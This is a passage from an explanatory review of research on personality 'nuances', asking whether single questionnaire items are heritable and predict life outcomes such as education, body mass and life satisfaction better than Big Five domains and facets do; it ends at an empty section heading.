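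Not every nuance seems to be heritable. The heritability estimate was zero for 51 of the 240 NEO residuals. For 17 of these, the twins' shared environment had a significant effect. The five items with the strongest evidence for such effects included believing in the value of honest behavior, wanting to get ahead and blaming oneself. These are exceptions, since the median effect of the shared environment was zero for NEO residuals and .02 for HEXACO residuals.

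Heritability figures for particular items are also much less trustworthy than the medians. If an item's specific part were much more heritable than others, it should be so in every country. But heritability rankings of the NEO residuals correlated only .04 to .24 between countries, and the HEXACO rankings correlated .05 to .52. Rankings by rater agreement were more consistent, correlating .59 between the German and Czech samples. Twin estimates contain more sampling error, which probably explains much of the difference.

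### Which items carry the most information

Items whose residuals are more stable also tend to have higher rater agreement and heritability. In the HEXACO data, the residuals' rater agreement correlated .68 with their stability and .65 with their heritability, while stability and heritability correlated .36. The corresponding NEO correlations were between .42 and .46. Random error would not produce this pattern, because an item that scored high on one of these measures by chance would be no more likely to score high on another.

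In the German study, all the estimates came from the same twins, so peculiarities of that sample could have affected several properties at once. The 2019 replication used data from Czechs for agreement, Americans for stability and twins in four other countries for heritability, and the properties were still correlated.

Items that are more stable also tend to be more visible to others and more heritable, partly because people's answers differ more on some items than on others. When Mõttus and colleagues held the spread of answers constant, the three properties still correlated at between .32 and .56. An item's wording may also matter, since an ambiguous question would weaken all three.

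The ranking of items stays largely similar after the broad traits are removed. For each property, the correlation between items' raw and residual values was between .68 and .81 in the HEXACO data, and between .58 and .73 in the NEO data. The quality of an item therefore depends on more than how well it measures its facet.

Henry and colleagues combined agreement, stability, heritability, retest reliability and spread into a single score for how informative each HEXACO item is. The highest-scoring item is about wanting to attend a classical music concert, and the lowest is about not wanting to be treated as superior. Four of the top five items belong to openness. Other informative items mention reading a map, cleaning or speaking in public, though one is a general judgment about feeling worthless. Items about sympathy for the less fortunate and having some likable qualities scored low, perhaps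 because most people agree with them.

The NEO results are similar. The residuals with the highest combined agreement and stability concern new foods, distressing films, crowded vacations, roller coasters and attending sports games. The weakest concern trust in other people, respectfulness, dependence on help, bad decisions when things get difficult and losing heart. In the German data, the depression and vulnerability facets had the least specific variance, and aesthetics and excitement seeking had the most.

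The best evidence for nuances thus comes largely from tastes, interests and concrete habits. Someone could accept this evidence and still doubt that liking roller coasters is a personality trait. Mõttus and colleagues respond that people may be born predisposed to enjoy roller coasters if they get the chance, even though nobody is born loving them. They compare this to vocabulary, which everyone has to learn even though vocabulary test scores are a good indicator of heritable intelligence. They also suggest that the underlying nuance may be broader, such as seeking excitement through speed, in which case items about motorcycles and downhill skiing should reflect it too.

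This is a plausible explanation of how a learned preference can be heritable, but it doesn't show that nuances of distress or trust are as well supported as nuances of taste. The medians cover all kinds of items, so a reader interested in one nuance needs the evidence for that item.

### Evidence from DNA

Twin studies estimate how much genes matter in total without identifying any of them. Genome-wide association studies examine millions of points where people's DNA commonly varies and check whether a particular variant is slightly more frequent among people with high scores. Researchers can also use the results to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with common variants taken together.

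Mõttus and colleagues suggest that nuances could help explain why such studies long had only modest success with personality. A variant that affects one nuance may have a noticeable effect on one item but almost none on the domain score. Suppose a domain has 48 items, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average correlation of .15 with the others. The domain score then has a standard deviation of about 19.7. If a variant raises the answer to one item by .05 and affects nothing else, the domain score rises by only .0025 standard deviations. Detecting that rise would take almost 400 times as many people as detecting the effect on the item.

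The direct test of whether nuances are heritable is to run a genome-wide study on each item separately, ideally on residuals, because the raw answers also reflect genetic influences on the facet and the domain.

The largest genetic study of personality so far examined the Big Five domains, not nuances. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (*Nature*, September 2026) combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each domain. It identified 1,260 genetic variants, 824 of them new. Common variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variation, depending on the domain.

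This is far below what twin studies of personality usually find. A referee quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File* called the DNA-based estimates "disturbingly small" by comparison and wanted the paper to address the discrepancy throughout. The two methods measure slightly different things, because genome-wide studies of this kind miss most of the influence of rare variants. Even so, a twin heritability of .14 for a typical residual is a poor guide to how many of the responsible variants researchers could find.

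The same referee objected to adjusting the results for perfect measurement, which no questionnaire achieves, and suggested assuming a reliability of about .80 instead. The preprint had given adjusted estimates of 10.5% to 16.2%. The published abstract gives 9.3% to 13.3% for questionnaires with typical reliability. The objection applies even more to nuances, because their corrections are much larger. A corrected stability of .83 or .94 describes an ideal measure of the nuance, but anyone using a single item gets the observed .39.

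The genetic associations were "highly consistent but not identical" across questionnaires, according to the published abstract. The May 2025 preprint of the same work, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* by Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, reports genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants affect two scores. Across four questionnaires, the genetic correlation for the same domain averaged .89, but it was .97 for neuroticism and only .68 for agreeableness. Just one region of the genome had effects that differed significantly between questionnaires. In Estonia, the genetic correlation between self-ratings and ratings by close others averaged .84. This makes it unlikely that the genetics of the broad traits mainly reflects how people see themselves, but that possibility remains open for nuances.

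Schwaba and colleagues also found higher heritability in questionnaires with higher internal consistency, whereas McCrae found no such relationship across the NEO facets. The two results are compatible. All NEO facets have eight items, so their internal consistency differs mainly because some facets have more varied content than others. Questionnaires in a collection of 46 groups probably differ a lot in length, and longer scales have higher internal consistency because they contain less error.

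Nuances can be heritable even when genetic consistency between questionnaires is high. Different questionnaires use different items, but the parts specific to each item largely average out when researchers add the items up. In the HEXACO medians, the heritable variance of an item is about .30, of which .09 is specific. If the rest is common to all items of the domain, two questionnaires with ten different items each would have a genetic correlation of .96. With four items each, it would be .90. An average of .89 is therefore compatible with heritable nuances, but it could also arise because the questionnaires emphasize different facets. Such differences may well explain the low figure for agreeableness, because researchers disagree about which facets belong to that domain.

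## Do single items predict life outcomes better than broad traits?

Single items usually predict life outcomes better than broad traits do, but the gain is often small in absolute terms. To compare them, researchers predict an outcome such as income twice, once from people's trait scores and once from their answers to the items that make up those scores. If every item measured only its trait, the separate answers would add almost nothing to the prediction.

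### How the comparison works

A prediction model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. A domain model of income has five weights, while an item model has 50 or more. Adding predictors always improves the fit to the data used to set the weights, even if the predictors are meaningless. With k random predictors and n people, ordinary regression seems to explain about k / (n − 1) of the variance. In a group of 2,670 people, five random numbers per person would seem to explain 0.2% of the variance in income, and 240 would seem to explain 9%. An item model would therefore fit the same data better than a domain model whether or not nuances matter.

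Researchers remove this advantage by splitting the sample. They fit the model on two-thirds or three-quarters of the people, then apply the same weights to everyone else. In that second group, the squared correlation between predicted and actual outcomes gives the variance explained. Chance patterns in the first group rarely recur in the second, so random numbers would explain almost none of the variance. Because the result of a single split depends partly on chance, researchers repeat this with 100 or more random splits and average the results.

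After the split, having many weights becomes a handicap. A model with 240 weights still picks up chance patterns while it is being fitted, and these make its predictions worse in new people. Penalized regression limits the damage by keeping the weights small. The usual version, the elastic net, looks for the weights that minimize, in simplified form,

average squared error + λ × [a × (sum of absolute weights) + (1 − a) × (sum of squared weights)]

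The number a sets the balance between the two kinds of penalty. The penalty on absolute weights sets the weights of unhelpful items to exactly zero. The penalty on squared weights gives similar items similar weights, rather than giving one of them most of the weight arbitrarily. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. To choose λ, researchers divide the first group into ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They keep the λ with the smallest average error, without using the people held back for the final test.

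Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, tested these safeguards on simulated data. They simulated 9,000 people whose outcomes and answers to 50 items depended only on five broad traits and chance. Domain models predicted outcomes more accurately in 83% of the comparisons, and item models were on average 96% as accurate. So if only broad traits mattered, items should predict slightly less accurately. But the simulated traits had no facets, so if items predict better in real data, the reason could be facets, nuances or both.

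### What the studies found

The real data came from 8,719 British people, born in the same week of 1958, who answered the 50 items at age 50. Seeboth and Mõttus predicted 40 outcomes, most of them recorded five years later. On average, domain models explained 4.18% of the variance and item models 5.45%, about 30% more. Item models explained more variance for 37 outcomes, and for 33 of these the two models' 99% confidence intervals didn't overlap. But those intervals only describe variation between random splits of the same people, so they don't show whether the gap would appear in another sample.

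Stewart and colleagues tried to replicate the result with a different sample, questionnaire and set of outcomes, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used data from 6,126 American adults who had answered the 60 items of the BFI-2 and reported on outcomes ranging from well-being to criminal behavior. Across 53 outcomes, domains explained 16.6% of the variance, facets 18.0% and items 20.9%. Items gave the best predictions for 51 of the outcomes. These percentages are much higher than in the British study, partly because many of the outcomes resembled personality traits.

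The BFI-2 has facet scores, which the British questionnaire lacked. Facets account for 1.4 of the 4.3 percentage points that items gain over domains, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from information that facet scores don't capture.

The gain was larger with a longer questionnaire. In *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, Mõttus, Bates and colleagues used the 240-item NEO-PI-3 to predict education, body mass index and eight health-related habits in Estonians. With self-ratings alone, the median variance explained was 4.1% for domains, 5.6% for facets and 8.1% for items. Averaging self-ratings with ratings by someone who knew the person raised the medians to 4.2%, 5.9% and 9.7%. Only the item models improved noticeably, probably because single answers contain the most error and so gain the most from averaging.

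More detailed scores didn't always predict better. In the combined ratings, facets explained only 2.6% of the variance in how much alcohol people drank, compared with 5.6% for domains, even though domain scores are sums of facet scores. Items also did worse than facets at predicting how often people ate sweets. Having more predictors therefore doesn't guarantee a better result in this kind of test.

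The largest reported gain comes from the smallest study, Nielsen and Kajonius's *Beyond the Big Five factors* (2024), in which 440 Swedish speakers answered a 120-item questionnaire and rated themselves on six outcomes, such as job satisfaction and empathy. Domains explained 12% of the variance on average, facets 22.5% and items 34%. But the item models had to set 120 weights using data from about 295 people, and at least one of the domain results looks too high. Based on the reported correlations, the best possible weighting of the five domains would explain only about 3% of the variance in empathy in the whole sample, yet the reported figure for new people is 7%. Predictions should normally get worse in new people, so some of the percentages are probably inflated. The three levels come in the same order as in the other studies, but this study is poor evidence for the size of the gain.

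The table gives the average variance explained in each study.

| Study | People | Items | Outcomes | Domain models | Facet models | Item models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeboth and Mõttus | 8,719 | 50 | 40 | 4.2% | – | 5.5% |
| Stewart and colleagues | 6,126 | 60 | 53 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Mõttus and colleagues, self-ratings | 3,561 | 240 | 10 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| Mõttus and colleagues, two raters | 3,241 | 240 | 10 | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.5% |
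| Nielsen and Kajonius | 440 | 120 | 6 | 12% | 22.5% | 34% |

Random splits show that weights carry over to other people from the same sample. Carrying over to a different sample is harder, but there is some evidence of it for body mass index. In their 2019 study of nuances in several countries, Mõttus and colleagues found that the associations between item residuals and body mass index in one group improved prediction in an independent sample.

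### Relative and absolute gains

A large percentage improvement can be a small absolute gain if the domains predicted almost nothing. In the British data, items explained 484% more variance than domains in how often people exercised, but this was a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. The 56% improvement for education was a larger absolute gain, from 13.6% to 21.2%.

The median gain across the 40 British outcomes was about one percentage point. Education, social class, income and internet use together accounted for over a third of the total gain, so a few outcomes connected with social position raised the average considerably. For many other outcomes, including job satisfaction, eating out and high blood pressure, items added less than half a point.

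The size of the improvement also depends on how it is averaged. In the American data, items explained an average of 20.9% of the variance and domains 16.6%, an improvement of 26%. Calculating the percentage improvement for each outcome and then averaging gives 42%. The Estonian figures are even more sensitive to the method. With two raters, item models were on average 10.4 times as accurate as domain models, but the median was only 2.1 times. Body mass index raises the average sharply because domains explained just 0.2% of its variance and items explained 14.1%.

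Another way to judge the gain is by how much items reduce the typical prediction error. If a model explains a share R² of the variance, its typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average for everyone. For the average British outcome, this factor is .979 with domains and .972 with items, so using items instead of domains reduces the typical error by less than 1%. The reduction is about 3% for the average American outcome and 11% for education in Estonia, where items raised the variance explained from 6.7% to 26.6%.

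A gain of one percentage point can still be useful to someone who makes thousands of decisions, such as a large employer, and it requires no new data collection if people have already answered the items. The difference between the two models is usually negligible when advising one person.

Some of the outcomes that items "predict" happened before people answered the questionnaire. The British participants answered it at 50, when most had finished their education decades earlier. Education may have influenced their answers, for example by giving them a larger vocabulary or more interest in abstract ideas. The largest gain in the study is therefore good evidence that items are more closely associated with education than domains are, but little evidence about whether nuances help people succeed at school.

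In two studies, the advantage of items over broad traits had almost no relation to how broad the outcome was. Seeboth and Mõttus had 19 people rate the breadth of each outcome, and Stewart and colleagues used 11 raters. Items might have been expected to help mainly with narrow outcomes, because a single habit might depend on one or two nuances, while a broad outcome such as education reflects many kinds of behavior over many years and might match a broad trait better. Life satisfaction, one of the broadest outcomes, is still a disputed case.

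### Can items predict without the broad traits?

Items predict life outcomes almost as well after the broad traits are removed from them. Seeboth and Mõttus used regression to remove the five domains from each item, then repeated the predictions with the residuals. The variance explained fell from 5.45% to 5.11%. In the American data, removing domains and facets lowered it from 20.9% to 20.0%. Stewart and colleagues suggest that nuances may provide "the whole of the predictive power", including the power that domains and facets seem to have.

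These results can't support that conclusion, because both teams used the usual method, which leaves each item out of its own domain or facet score. A model that uses all the residuals at once can then reconstruct the domain score.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that a domain has ten items, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of .30 with every other item. Let S be the sum of all ten answers, measured from the average. The weight for predicting one item from the other nine is

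b = .30 / (1 + 8 × .30) = .088

and the residual of an item is

residual = item − .088 × (S − item)

Someone who scores one point above average on every item has a predicted score of .088 × 9 = .79 on each, which leaves a residual of .21. Each residual is small, but all ten point in the same direction. Adding up the residuals for any person gives

sum of residuals = S − .088 × (10 × S − S) = .21 × S

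The sum of the residuals is therefore proportional to the domain score, so a model that weights all ten residuals equally makes the same predictions as one that uses the domain score. Each residual retains a small part of the trait, and these parts add up when a model combines many residuals.

In real data, items correlate unequally and the researchers also remove the other domains, so summing the residuals no longer gives the exact domain score. But each residual is still a fixed combination of the original answers, and there are as many residuals as items, so except in unusual cases we can solve for every original answer. A model fitted to the residuals without a penalty could therefore make the same predictions as one fitted to the items, whether the useful information came from the domains or from the individual items.

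The elastic net's penalty on large weights makes this recovery harder. In the example, reproducing the domain score from the residuals takes weights almost five times as large as reproducing it from the items. With many people and few predictors, the best penalty is weak, so the model should recover nearly everything, but it should recover less with many predictors and fewer people.

The published results fit this explanation. When Stewart and colleagues removed the domains from the 15 BFI-2 facets, leaving each facet out of its own domain score, the facets explained 18.0% of the variance both before and after. They also removed a general tendency to describe oneself favorably by regressing each item on the sum of all the others. Correlations between single domains and outcomes fell by almost half on average, but a model that weighted all five domains together could again recover most of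 what was removed, explaining 16.5% of the variance compared with 16.6% before.

The Estonian models, which used 240 items and were fitted on about 2,400 people, lost much more. Removing the facets reduced the average variance explained from 10.5% to 5.5%. The drop was only from 26.6% to 23.9% for education, but from 10.4% to 2.1% for how often people ate vegetables and fruit. What the items share therefore seems to matter a great deal for some outcomes. The remaining 5.5% can't be credited entirely to nuances, since the models may have recovered part of the broad traits.

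A cleaner test would keep each item in its domain score when removing that score from the item. The residuals, and any weighted sum of them, would then be uncorrelated with every domain score in the group used to calculate them, so the broad traits could not contribute to the prediction unnoticed. This method would also remove some of the items' specific variance, so it would probably underestimate what nuances contribute.

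The original comparison between items and domains doesn't have this problem. If the 50 answers predict outcomes in new people better than the five totals do, they must contain useful information that the totals lack. The gap may understate that information, because each domain total also includes the specific variance of its items.

Seeboth and Mõttus recalculated the domain scores without the five items that best predicted each outcome. The domains then explained 19% less variance, compared with only about 1% less when five random items were removed. Shorter scales are slightly less reliable, but that can't account for a drop of 19%. Some of the domains' apparent predictive power must therefore come from a few items.

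The full set of items explained about 61% more variance than these shortened domains, compared with 30% more than the full domains. Seeboth and Mõttus consider this a somewhat fairer comparison that may still underestimate the role of nuances, because other predictive items stayed in the domain scores. But they removed the items that helped most and kept any whose specific variance made the predictions worse. The shortened score therefore probably predicts less well than a neutral measure of the same trait would, and 61% may well be too high.

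### Polynuanced outcomes

Seeboth and Mõttus call an outcome "polynuanced" if it is associated with many nuances, each of which has only a small effect. They took the idea from genetics, where most complex characteristics are polygenic, meaning that they depend on hundreds or thousands of genetic variants. Geneticists estimate the effect of each variant in one sample, then add up the effects of the variants that a new person carries. The result is a polygenic score. A polynuance score does the same with answers to a questionnaire:

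polynuance score = w₁ × item 1 + w₂ × item 2 + … + wₖ × item k

A polynuance score weights each questionnaire item separately, with different weights for each outcome. Researchers calculate the weights using data from people other than those whose outcomes they want to predict. Every item model described above is in effect a polynuance score. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire from 1940, already had scales made of items chosen for what they predicted, but those scales didn't necessarily weight each item separately, and researchers used the same scales for many purposes.

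Items weakly associated with an outcome can be worth keeping, for the same reason that weakly associated genetic variants can. In a study of intelligence that Seeboth and Mõttus cite, variants with p-values as high as .26, far above the usual cutoff of .05, still improved predictions in new samples. Similarly, a hundred items might predict an outcome well together even if each association is too small to detect with confidence. Testing items one at a time could therefore reveal no associations even if the outcome is polynuanced.

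In the Estonian data, the number of items with nonzero weights ranged from 37 for eating vegetables to 143 for education. These counts don't show how many nuances affect each outcome, because an item can receive a weight by standing in for a related nuance that the questionnaire lacks. Similarly, a genetic variant can predict a disease because people tend to inherit it along with the variant responsible. Items may also receive weights because they help the model reconstruct a broad trait.

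If items still predict an outcome better than domains after the most predictive items are removed, that is better evidence that the outcome is polynuanced. For the ten most predictable British outcomes, items explained 27% more variance than domains. After Seeboth and Mõttus removed the ten most predictive items from both kinds of model, the advantage was still 21%. For the least predictable outcomes, domains predicted as well as items or better after only a few items were removed. The polynuanced account therefore fits some outcomes much better than others.

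In an example from Stewart and colleagues, people high in identity foreclosure (committing to an identity without having explored the alternatives) tended to describe themselves as full of energy but rarely excited or eager. Both items belong to the same facet, so adding them together as usual would hide this pattern. Criminal behavior correlated most strongly (.20 to .27) with items about irresponsibility, starting arguments, being unforgiving, being cold and leaving a mess. These items come from several facets and domains, and no familiar trait covers all of them.

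Item models also make predictions that are more specific to each outcome, a property called discriminant validity. Domain models tend to associate most good outcomes with the same desirable traits, so a prediction of one good outcome often works fairly well for another. Stewart and colleagues measured this overlap by correlating the prediction for each outcome with the other outcomes, then dividing by how well the models predicted the intended outcomes. A value of 1 would mean that predictions worked equally well for other outcomes. Among participants who took the first of two surveys, the average was .45 for domains, .40 for facets and .31 for items. Among those who took the second, it was .34, .28 and .24.

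Part of this difference is unavoidable because every domain prediction is a weighted sum of the same five scores. Even if those scores were unrelated and the weights were random, two predictions would correlate about .37 on average, ignoring the sign, compared with about .10 for 60 unrelated items. The greater specificity of item models is still useful, but some of it would appear even if nuances had no special connection with the outcomes.

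The parallel with genetics has limits. Inherited DNA comes before any life outcome and doesn't change in response to it, whereas questionnaire answers can change after a divorce, a promotion or an illness. There is also no fixed list of nuances to search, so a polynuance score depends heavily on which items the questionnaire includes.

### Questionnaires built for nuances

The questionnaires in these studies weren't designed to measure nuances, and some of their items overlap heavily. The British one had one item on whether people often felt blue and another on whether they seldom did. A less repetitive set of items might predict better.

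*Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* sets out six steps for building a personality taxonomy. Researchers start with a very broad pool of items, then examine and document the properties of each. They keep items that people answer consistently on a retest, check whether different raters agree on them, and try them in varied populations. Finally, they test what the items predict.

Condon and colleagues suggest starting with the International Personality Item Pool, a free collection of more than 3,500 items. They prefer short phrases to single adjectives because many people find the adjectives unclear. Few people know the word "arbitrative", for example, but anyone can say whether friends and family often ask them to help settle fights. A phrase can also specify the situation, which matters for a word like "fearful".

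*Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus) describes how the 198 items in *The 100 Nuances of Personality* were chosen. Items had to have acceptable retest reliability, agreement between raters and spread of answers, without overlapping too much with other items. Some similar pairs were kept because they help to detect people who agree with everything or to measure traits that a single item captures poorly. The pool covers the Big Five and also envy, humor, competitiveness, sexuality and spirituality, which standard questionnaires mostly leave out.

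The Estonian Biobank holds DNA samples and health records from about a fifth of the country's adults. According to *Cohort Profiles*, 77,400 of its participants rated themselves on the pool's items in 2021 and 2022, and other people rated 21,986 of these participants. This group is about twenty times as large as an earlier group of 3,640 who took the NEO-PI-3. Sample size matters for item models because they have many weights to estimate.

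Anni and colleagues used this data to compare people in different jobs. They had self-ratings from 68,540 people and ratings by others for 19,989 of them. After they adjusted for age and gender, differences between occupations accounted for 7% of the variance in openness, 4% in extraversion, 3% in neuroticism, and 2% each in agreeableness and conscientiousness.

Some single items differed more between jobs than the broad traits did. Occupation accounted for 12% of the variance in wanting to be in charge, 9% in avoiding public speaking, 9% in needing a creative outlet and 8% in being interested in science. Managers of childcare services scored highest on wanting to be in charge, and filing clerks and kitchen helpers scored lowest. Actors and visual artists had the greatest need for a creative outlet. Occupations ranked similarly when other people did the rating, with correlations between .67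 and .92 for the items that differed most, so the differences don't just reflect how people in certain jobs like to see themselves.

Occupation accounts for three times as much variance in one neuroticism item, avoiding public speaking, as in neuroticism as a whole, even though a single answer contains more error. A career adviser who knew only someone's neuroticism score would miss a characteristic that differs much more between occupations.

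Most items didn't have this advantage. Only 23 of the 188 items that Anni and colleagues tested reached 4%, the figure for extraversion. With so many items, it isn't surprising that the best few beat all five domains. The study also measured how much people in different jobs differ, and didn't test how well items would predict a new person's occupation. It supports using a few well-chosen nuances alongside the Big Five, but gives no reason to think that a random item would be more informative to an adviser than a domain score.

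## When is the gain from single items small or misleading?

An item can predict an outcome simply because it measures nearly the same thing. People who agree that they often eat too much probably weigh more than average, and this can be explained without a theory of personality. It is also uncertain which way cause and effect run, whether very broad outcomes need broad predictors, and whether item models work outside the large samples used to build them.

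### Items that restate the outcome

Body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) is especially prone to this problem. Researchers had linked it to the impulsiveness facet of the NEO questionnaires, which suggests that impulsive people tend to be heavier. But Vainik, Mõttus and colleagues found in *Are Trait–Outcome Associations Caused by Scales or Particular Items?* (2015) that the facet's two items about overeating drove the association. So overlap between items and outcome can mislead at the facet level too, and detecting it requires an analysis of single items.

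*Body mass is linked with a broad range of personality nuances* (Arumäe, Vainik and Mõttus, 2022) correlated body mass index with more than 700 items from three questionnaires. One was the IPIP-NEO, a free 300-item questionnaire with the same five domains as the NEO. The table gives the size of the strongest correlations, ignoring their sign. The last column leaves out items about eating, overindulging or resisting temptation, and one item about being healthy for one's age.

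| Questionnaire | People | Strongest domain | Strongest item | Strongest remaining item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-PI-3 | 3,562 | .06 | .26 (eating excessively) | .13 (giving up on self-improvement) |
| IPIP-NEO | 37,971 | .11 | .42 (eating too much) | .10 (yelling at people) |
| 100 Nuances | 1,101 | .08 | .21 (controlling cravings) | .20 (overspending) |

Arumäe and colleagues set aside fewer items, so they report a top correlation of .21 for items and .11 for domains. But the .21 comes from the item about cravings, which many people would take to be about food. Under the stricter rule, the best IPIP-NEO item predicts weight no better than the neuroticism domain does. Picking the best of several hundred items also exaggerates how well items predict it. In the smallest sample, the largest of 257 correlations would be about .09 by chance, even if no item were related to weight.

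In their German twin study, Mõttus and colleagues tested whether items relate to body mass index after controlling for all 30 facets. They made five predictions from the items' content, and three held in both self-ratings and informant ratings. Heavier twins were more likely than their facet scores would predict to overeat their favorite foods, give up on self-improvement programs and plan trips in detail. The correlations ranged from .08 to .21 in self-ratings and from .09 to .32 in informant ratings. In Estonia, the result for the food item replicated well (.14 and .19), but the correlations for the self-improvement item were only .06 and .07. The trip-planning item had a correlation of .04, and only in self-ratings.

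Mõttus and colleagues concede that a link between overeating and being overweight is close to a tautology. They find the self-improvement item more informative and suggest that frequent follow-ups might help dieters. But this item may also overlap with the outcome, because anyone who has abandoned several diets and is still heavy can truthfully agree with it.

Measuring eating separately is a better way to judge the overlap. A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Nearly Half of BMI Variance Is Explained by Personality Traits*, does this with self-ratings and informant ratings of 15,571 Estonians. In its model, about 20% of the association between personality and body mass index runs through eating behavior. Personality and eating together explain 46.8% of the variance. The published weights imply that personality without the separate eating measure would explain about 39%, so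 the title slightly overstates personality's share. If the personality score contains items about cravings or temptation, the 20% figure is too low.

Overlap is a much weaker objection for most other outcomes. Seeboth and Mõttus point out that some of the largest relative gains in their British data were for voting, smoking, self-employment and education, none of which their 50 items mention. Mõttus and colleagues also conclude from their Estonian study of ten outcomes that overlap doesn't explain the advantage of items.

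### Which came first?

Mõttus and colleagues put the item about planning trips on the list because they suspected that being heavy makes travel harder, so heavier people have to plan more. If so, the outcome, weight, would affect the answer to the item.

In *Body mass predicts personality development across 18 years*, Arumäe, Mõttus and Vainik tested whether personality predicts later body mass, and the reverse, in 12,235 Americans who were 53 on average at the start. Their models included both domains and items. According to PsyPost's *Body weight might contribute to adults' personality development, study finds* (2023), personality predicted later body mass index, but the researchers found "no clear support" for a causal influence of personality on weight. They thought it more likely that weight influences how personality develops. PsyPost calls these effects practically negligible, so they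 can't account for much of the correlation either. A third factor, such as education or genes, could affect both.

The direction of causation doesn't matter for predicting an outcome, but it is very important when trying to change the outcome by changing a nuance. For example, teaching people to plan their trips less carefully would not make them lose weight.

### Do broad outcomes need broad predictors?

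The German twin study gives some support to the idea that nuances matter mainly for narrow outcomes. The part of an answer specific to enjoying sports games correlated .48 with a separate measure of interest in sports, though the two obviously overlap.

The broad outcomes in that study were conservatism and life satisfaction. Only three of the 240 self-rated item residuals correlated significantly with conservatism. None correlated significantly with life satisfaction, although 56 of the raw items did. Mõttus and colleagues concluded that for very broad outcomes, researchers "may safely rely on amalgamated scales".

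Seeboth and Mõttus later objected that life satisfaction could still be polynuanced, and the study by Mõttus and colleagues was probably too small to rule this out. Only about 400 twins took part in the wave that measured life satisfaction. Because they ran 240 tests, Mõttus and colleagues required a p-value below .0002, which in a sample that size takes a correlation of about .18. More than half of a typical residual is noise, so a nuance that truly correlates .25 with life satisfaction would produce an observed correlation of only about .15, which the study would probably have missed.

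Seeboth and Mõttus's own test isn't conclusive either. It found almost no relation between an outcome's breadth and the advantage of items (correlations between −.09 and 0), but with only 40 outcomes, it could have missed a true correlation of about −.3. The 19 raters agreed poorly about breadth (a reliability of .18 for a single rater), although averaging their ratings raised the reliability to .81. They also judged how broad an outcome sounds, which may differ from how many separate causes it has. Still, the result rules out the simple rule of using items for narrow outcomes and domains for broad ones.

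### The dispute over life satisfaction

Mõttus, Realo and colleagues examined life satisfaction again in a much larger study, *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (2024), with 20,886 Estonian speakers, 768 Russian speakers living in Estonia and 600 English speakers, most of them in Europe. Participants rated themselves on items from the 100 Nuances pool, and someone who knew them rated them on the same items.

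Mõttus and colleagues measured life satisfaction with three items: being happy with one's life, feeling that it lacks direction and having a dark outlook on the future. To avoid overlap, they dropped an item about hopelessness, which was as closely related to these three as they were to one another. After they also removed near-duplicates and a few other items, 136 personality items remained.

They then estimated what the correlations would be without random error or biases specific to one rater. For a trait x and life satisfaction y,

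r_true = √[ r(x self, y other) × r(x other, y self) / ( r(x self, x other) × r(y self, y other) ) ]

The top of the fraction uses only correlations between different people's ratings, so a cheerful mood on the day can't inflate them. The bottom corrects for imperfect agreement between the two raters. For emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), the correlations on top were .28 and .21, and agreement was .56 for the trait and .48 for life satisfaction. The result is √(.0588 / .2688) = .47.

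The same method gives a corrected accuracy for whole prediction models. Mõttus and colleagues built all the models on data from Estonians and tested them on other Estonians and the two smaller samples.

| Predictors | Estonian | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains | .79 | .74 | .64 |
| All items | .88 | .90 | .84 |
| Three items | .81 | .82 | .82 |

Squaring the figures for all items gives 71% to 81% of the variance, which is the source of the headline claim of about 80%. The three items in the last row are about feeling misunderstood, finding nothing exciting and postponing decisions.

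These estimates assume perfect measurement, and real predictions are much less accurate. When the models predicted people's own life satisfaction from another person's description of their personality, the correlation was .45, which explains about 20% of the variance. Even a correlation of .90 would leave about a quarter of people in the wrong third of the distribution.

Mõttus and colleagues compared items with domains but not with facets, so the items' advantage could come from facets, nuances or both. Ulrich Schimmack examined this in Replication Index's *Nuisances in personality and wellbeing research*, using the English sample because its data were public. Two facets, depression and cheerfulness, explained about 80% of the variance in life satisfaction. Adding the items about feeling misunderstood and finding nothing exciting raised the figure only from 81.2% to 83.3%.

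The two facets explained almost all of the variance in the excitement item. They left 46% of the error-corrected variance unexplained in the item about feeling misunderstood, but that item's contribution to the prediction was uncertain (p = .03). Schimmack concludes that nuances add at most about two percentage points.

This seriously challenges the idea that life satisfaction depends on nuances, but it doesn't settle the matter. Schimmack tested two items on 600 people, and many weak nuances could still add up. The two items also explained 82% on their own, so one could equally say that the facets add only about one point to the items. Because both pairs carry nearly the same information, crediting the facets is a choice, though a reasonable one, since the facets are familiar and have predicted life satisfaction in earlier studies.

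The facets may also overlap with life satisfaction. Depression scales often ask about hopelessness and worthlessness, and Mõttus and colleagues excluded the hopelessness item because it was too close to life satisfaction. If Schimmack's depression facet includes a hopelessness item, part of his 80% comes from that overlap.

Schimmack also doubts the total of 80% and thinks personality's share is about half. Earlier studies usually found between a third and a half. He suspects that people answered the life satisfaction items as if they were personality items, because the questionnaire mixed the two. In the English sample, self-ratings and informant ratings of life satisfaction also correlated .74 in his error-corrected model, while .3 to .4 is typical. He suggests that some pairs didn't answer independently, or that one person filled in both forms.

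The 2024 paper contains evidence on some of this. After correction for error, its three-item measure correlated between .80 and .95 with a standard life satisfaction scale, depending on the language. Among Estonians, it also correlated .87, again after correction, with satisfaction across eight areas of life, such as job, health and finances. When Mõttus and colleagues used only self-ratings of life satisfaction, accuracy was still as high as .83. These checks make it unlikely that the three items measure something entirely different from life satisfaction. They can't show whether mixing the items changed people's answers, so Schimmack proposes an experiment that varies the context of the items.

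The results for life satisfaction are therefore good evidence that five domain scores leave out a lot, but only weak evidence that nuances add much once the right facets are included. In the American data on 53 outcomes, by contrast, about two-thirds of the nuances' gain over domains remained after accounting for facets.

### When one person rates everything

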